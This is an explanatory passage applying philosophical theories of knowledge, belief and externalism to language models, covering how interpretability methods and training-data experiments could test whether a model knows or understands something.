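Most philosophers also think that a true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time only by luck. A traditional definition therefore requires justification as well as truth. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described beliefs that are true and justified but still seem to be right only by luck, and the stopped clock can be read as such a case. *Reliabilists* instead require that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Robert Nozick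 required that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is a basic mental state that cannot be defined as belief plus further conditions.

Interpretability can help test whether a model meets some of these conditions. A model that guesses birthplaces from the sound of names may be right about one person but wrong about many others. If researchers find that the model relied on such a rule, they have evidence that it did not know the birthplace, which they could not have got from the correct answer alone. Some philosophers also think that knowing something requires access to one's reasons for believing it. On that view, the dispute over whether models can introspect is also relevant.

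Reliability also depends on how a network came to have its weights. Two networks could have identical weights even though one learned from encyclopaedias and the other from random sentences that happened to match them. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both, yet on many accounts of knowledge only the first knows where the Eiffel Tower is. In a more realistic case, a researcher edits a made-up claim into a model and later discovers that it is true.

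This limits what researchers can learn by inspecting a finished network, but they can often study how it was trained too. Developers can search the training data for the source of a fact. They can even come close to testing Nozick's condition with an experiment that no one could run on a person. They train a second model on texts altered to say something else and check whether its answer changes. Deeb and Roger's definition of removed information relies on a similar comparison.

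Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge requires belief. In a well-known example, a nervous student gives the right dates for English kings while convinced that he is guessing. Some say he knows the dates but doesn't believe them. Gemma's ranking of the bus makers is somewhat similar, except that the student gives the right answer.

### Content that depends on the outside world

Even what a belief is about may depend on more than the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When a person on Earth says "water", the word refers to H₂O, but when that person's double on Twin Earth says it, it refers to XYZ, even if the two are alike inside in every relevant respect. The view that what a word or belief is about depends partly on the surroundings is called *externalism*.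 If it also holds for AI systems, identical networks on the two planets would have different beliefs, and no inspection of weights or activations could distinguish them.

Some people even doubt that a model trained on text has enough contact with water to think about it at all. In reply, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use externalism to argue that a model's words can refer because they come from a community of speakers whose words refer. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead place meaning in the relations between a model's internal states, which researchers could discover by inspecting the model.

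Chalmers gives several ways for propositional interpretability to deal with externalism. Researchers can treat facts about the environment as part of the evidence, although they may not always know which facts matter. They can also look for *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. For example, they could log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", since that description fits both twins. This should usually be enough to predict what a model will do, because the two networks would produce the same words given the same inputs. However, researchers would still need to know which planet a network is on to decide whether its words are true.

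### Kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with three tiers of understanding, each of which involves seeing connections. *Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does by responding to both text and pictures of the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts and updates them when things change, as Othello-GPT does when discs change colour. *Principled* understanding replaces memorised facts with a general procedure that connects them. For example, one small network stopped relying on memorised sums and began adding angles on a circle.

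A model can reach different tiers on different subjects. The toothache edit did not carry over to synonyms, which suggests that it did not change a concept shared by those words. The tiers describe internal structure, so researchers can use interpretability to test for them without first settling what belief is. Reaching a tier doesn't make a model's understanding humanlike. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model may run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds. Someone who assumes that its correct sums come from a single method, as a child's might after learning to carry, will misjudge where it is likely to go wrong.
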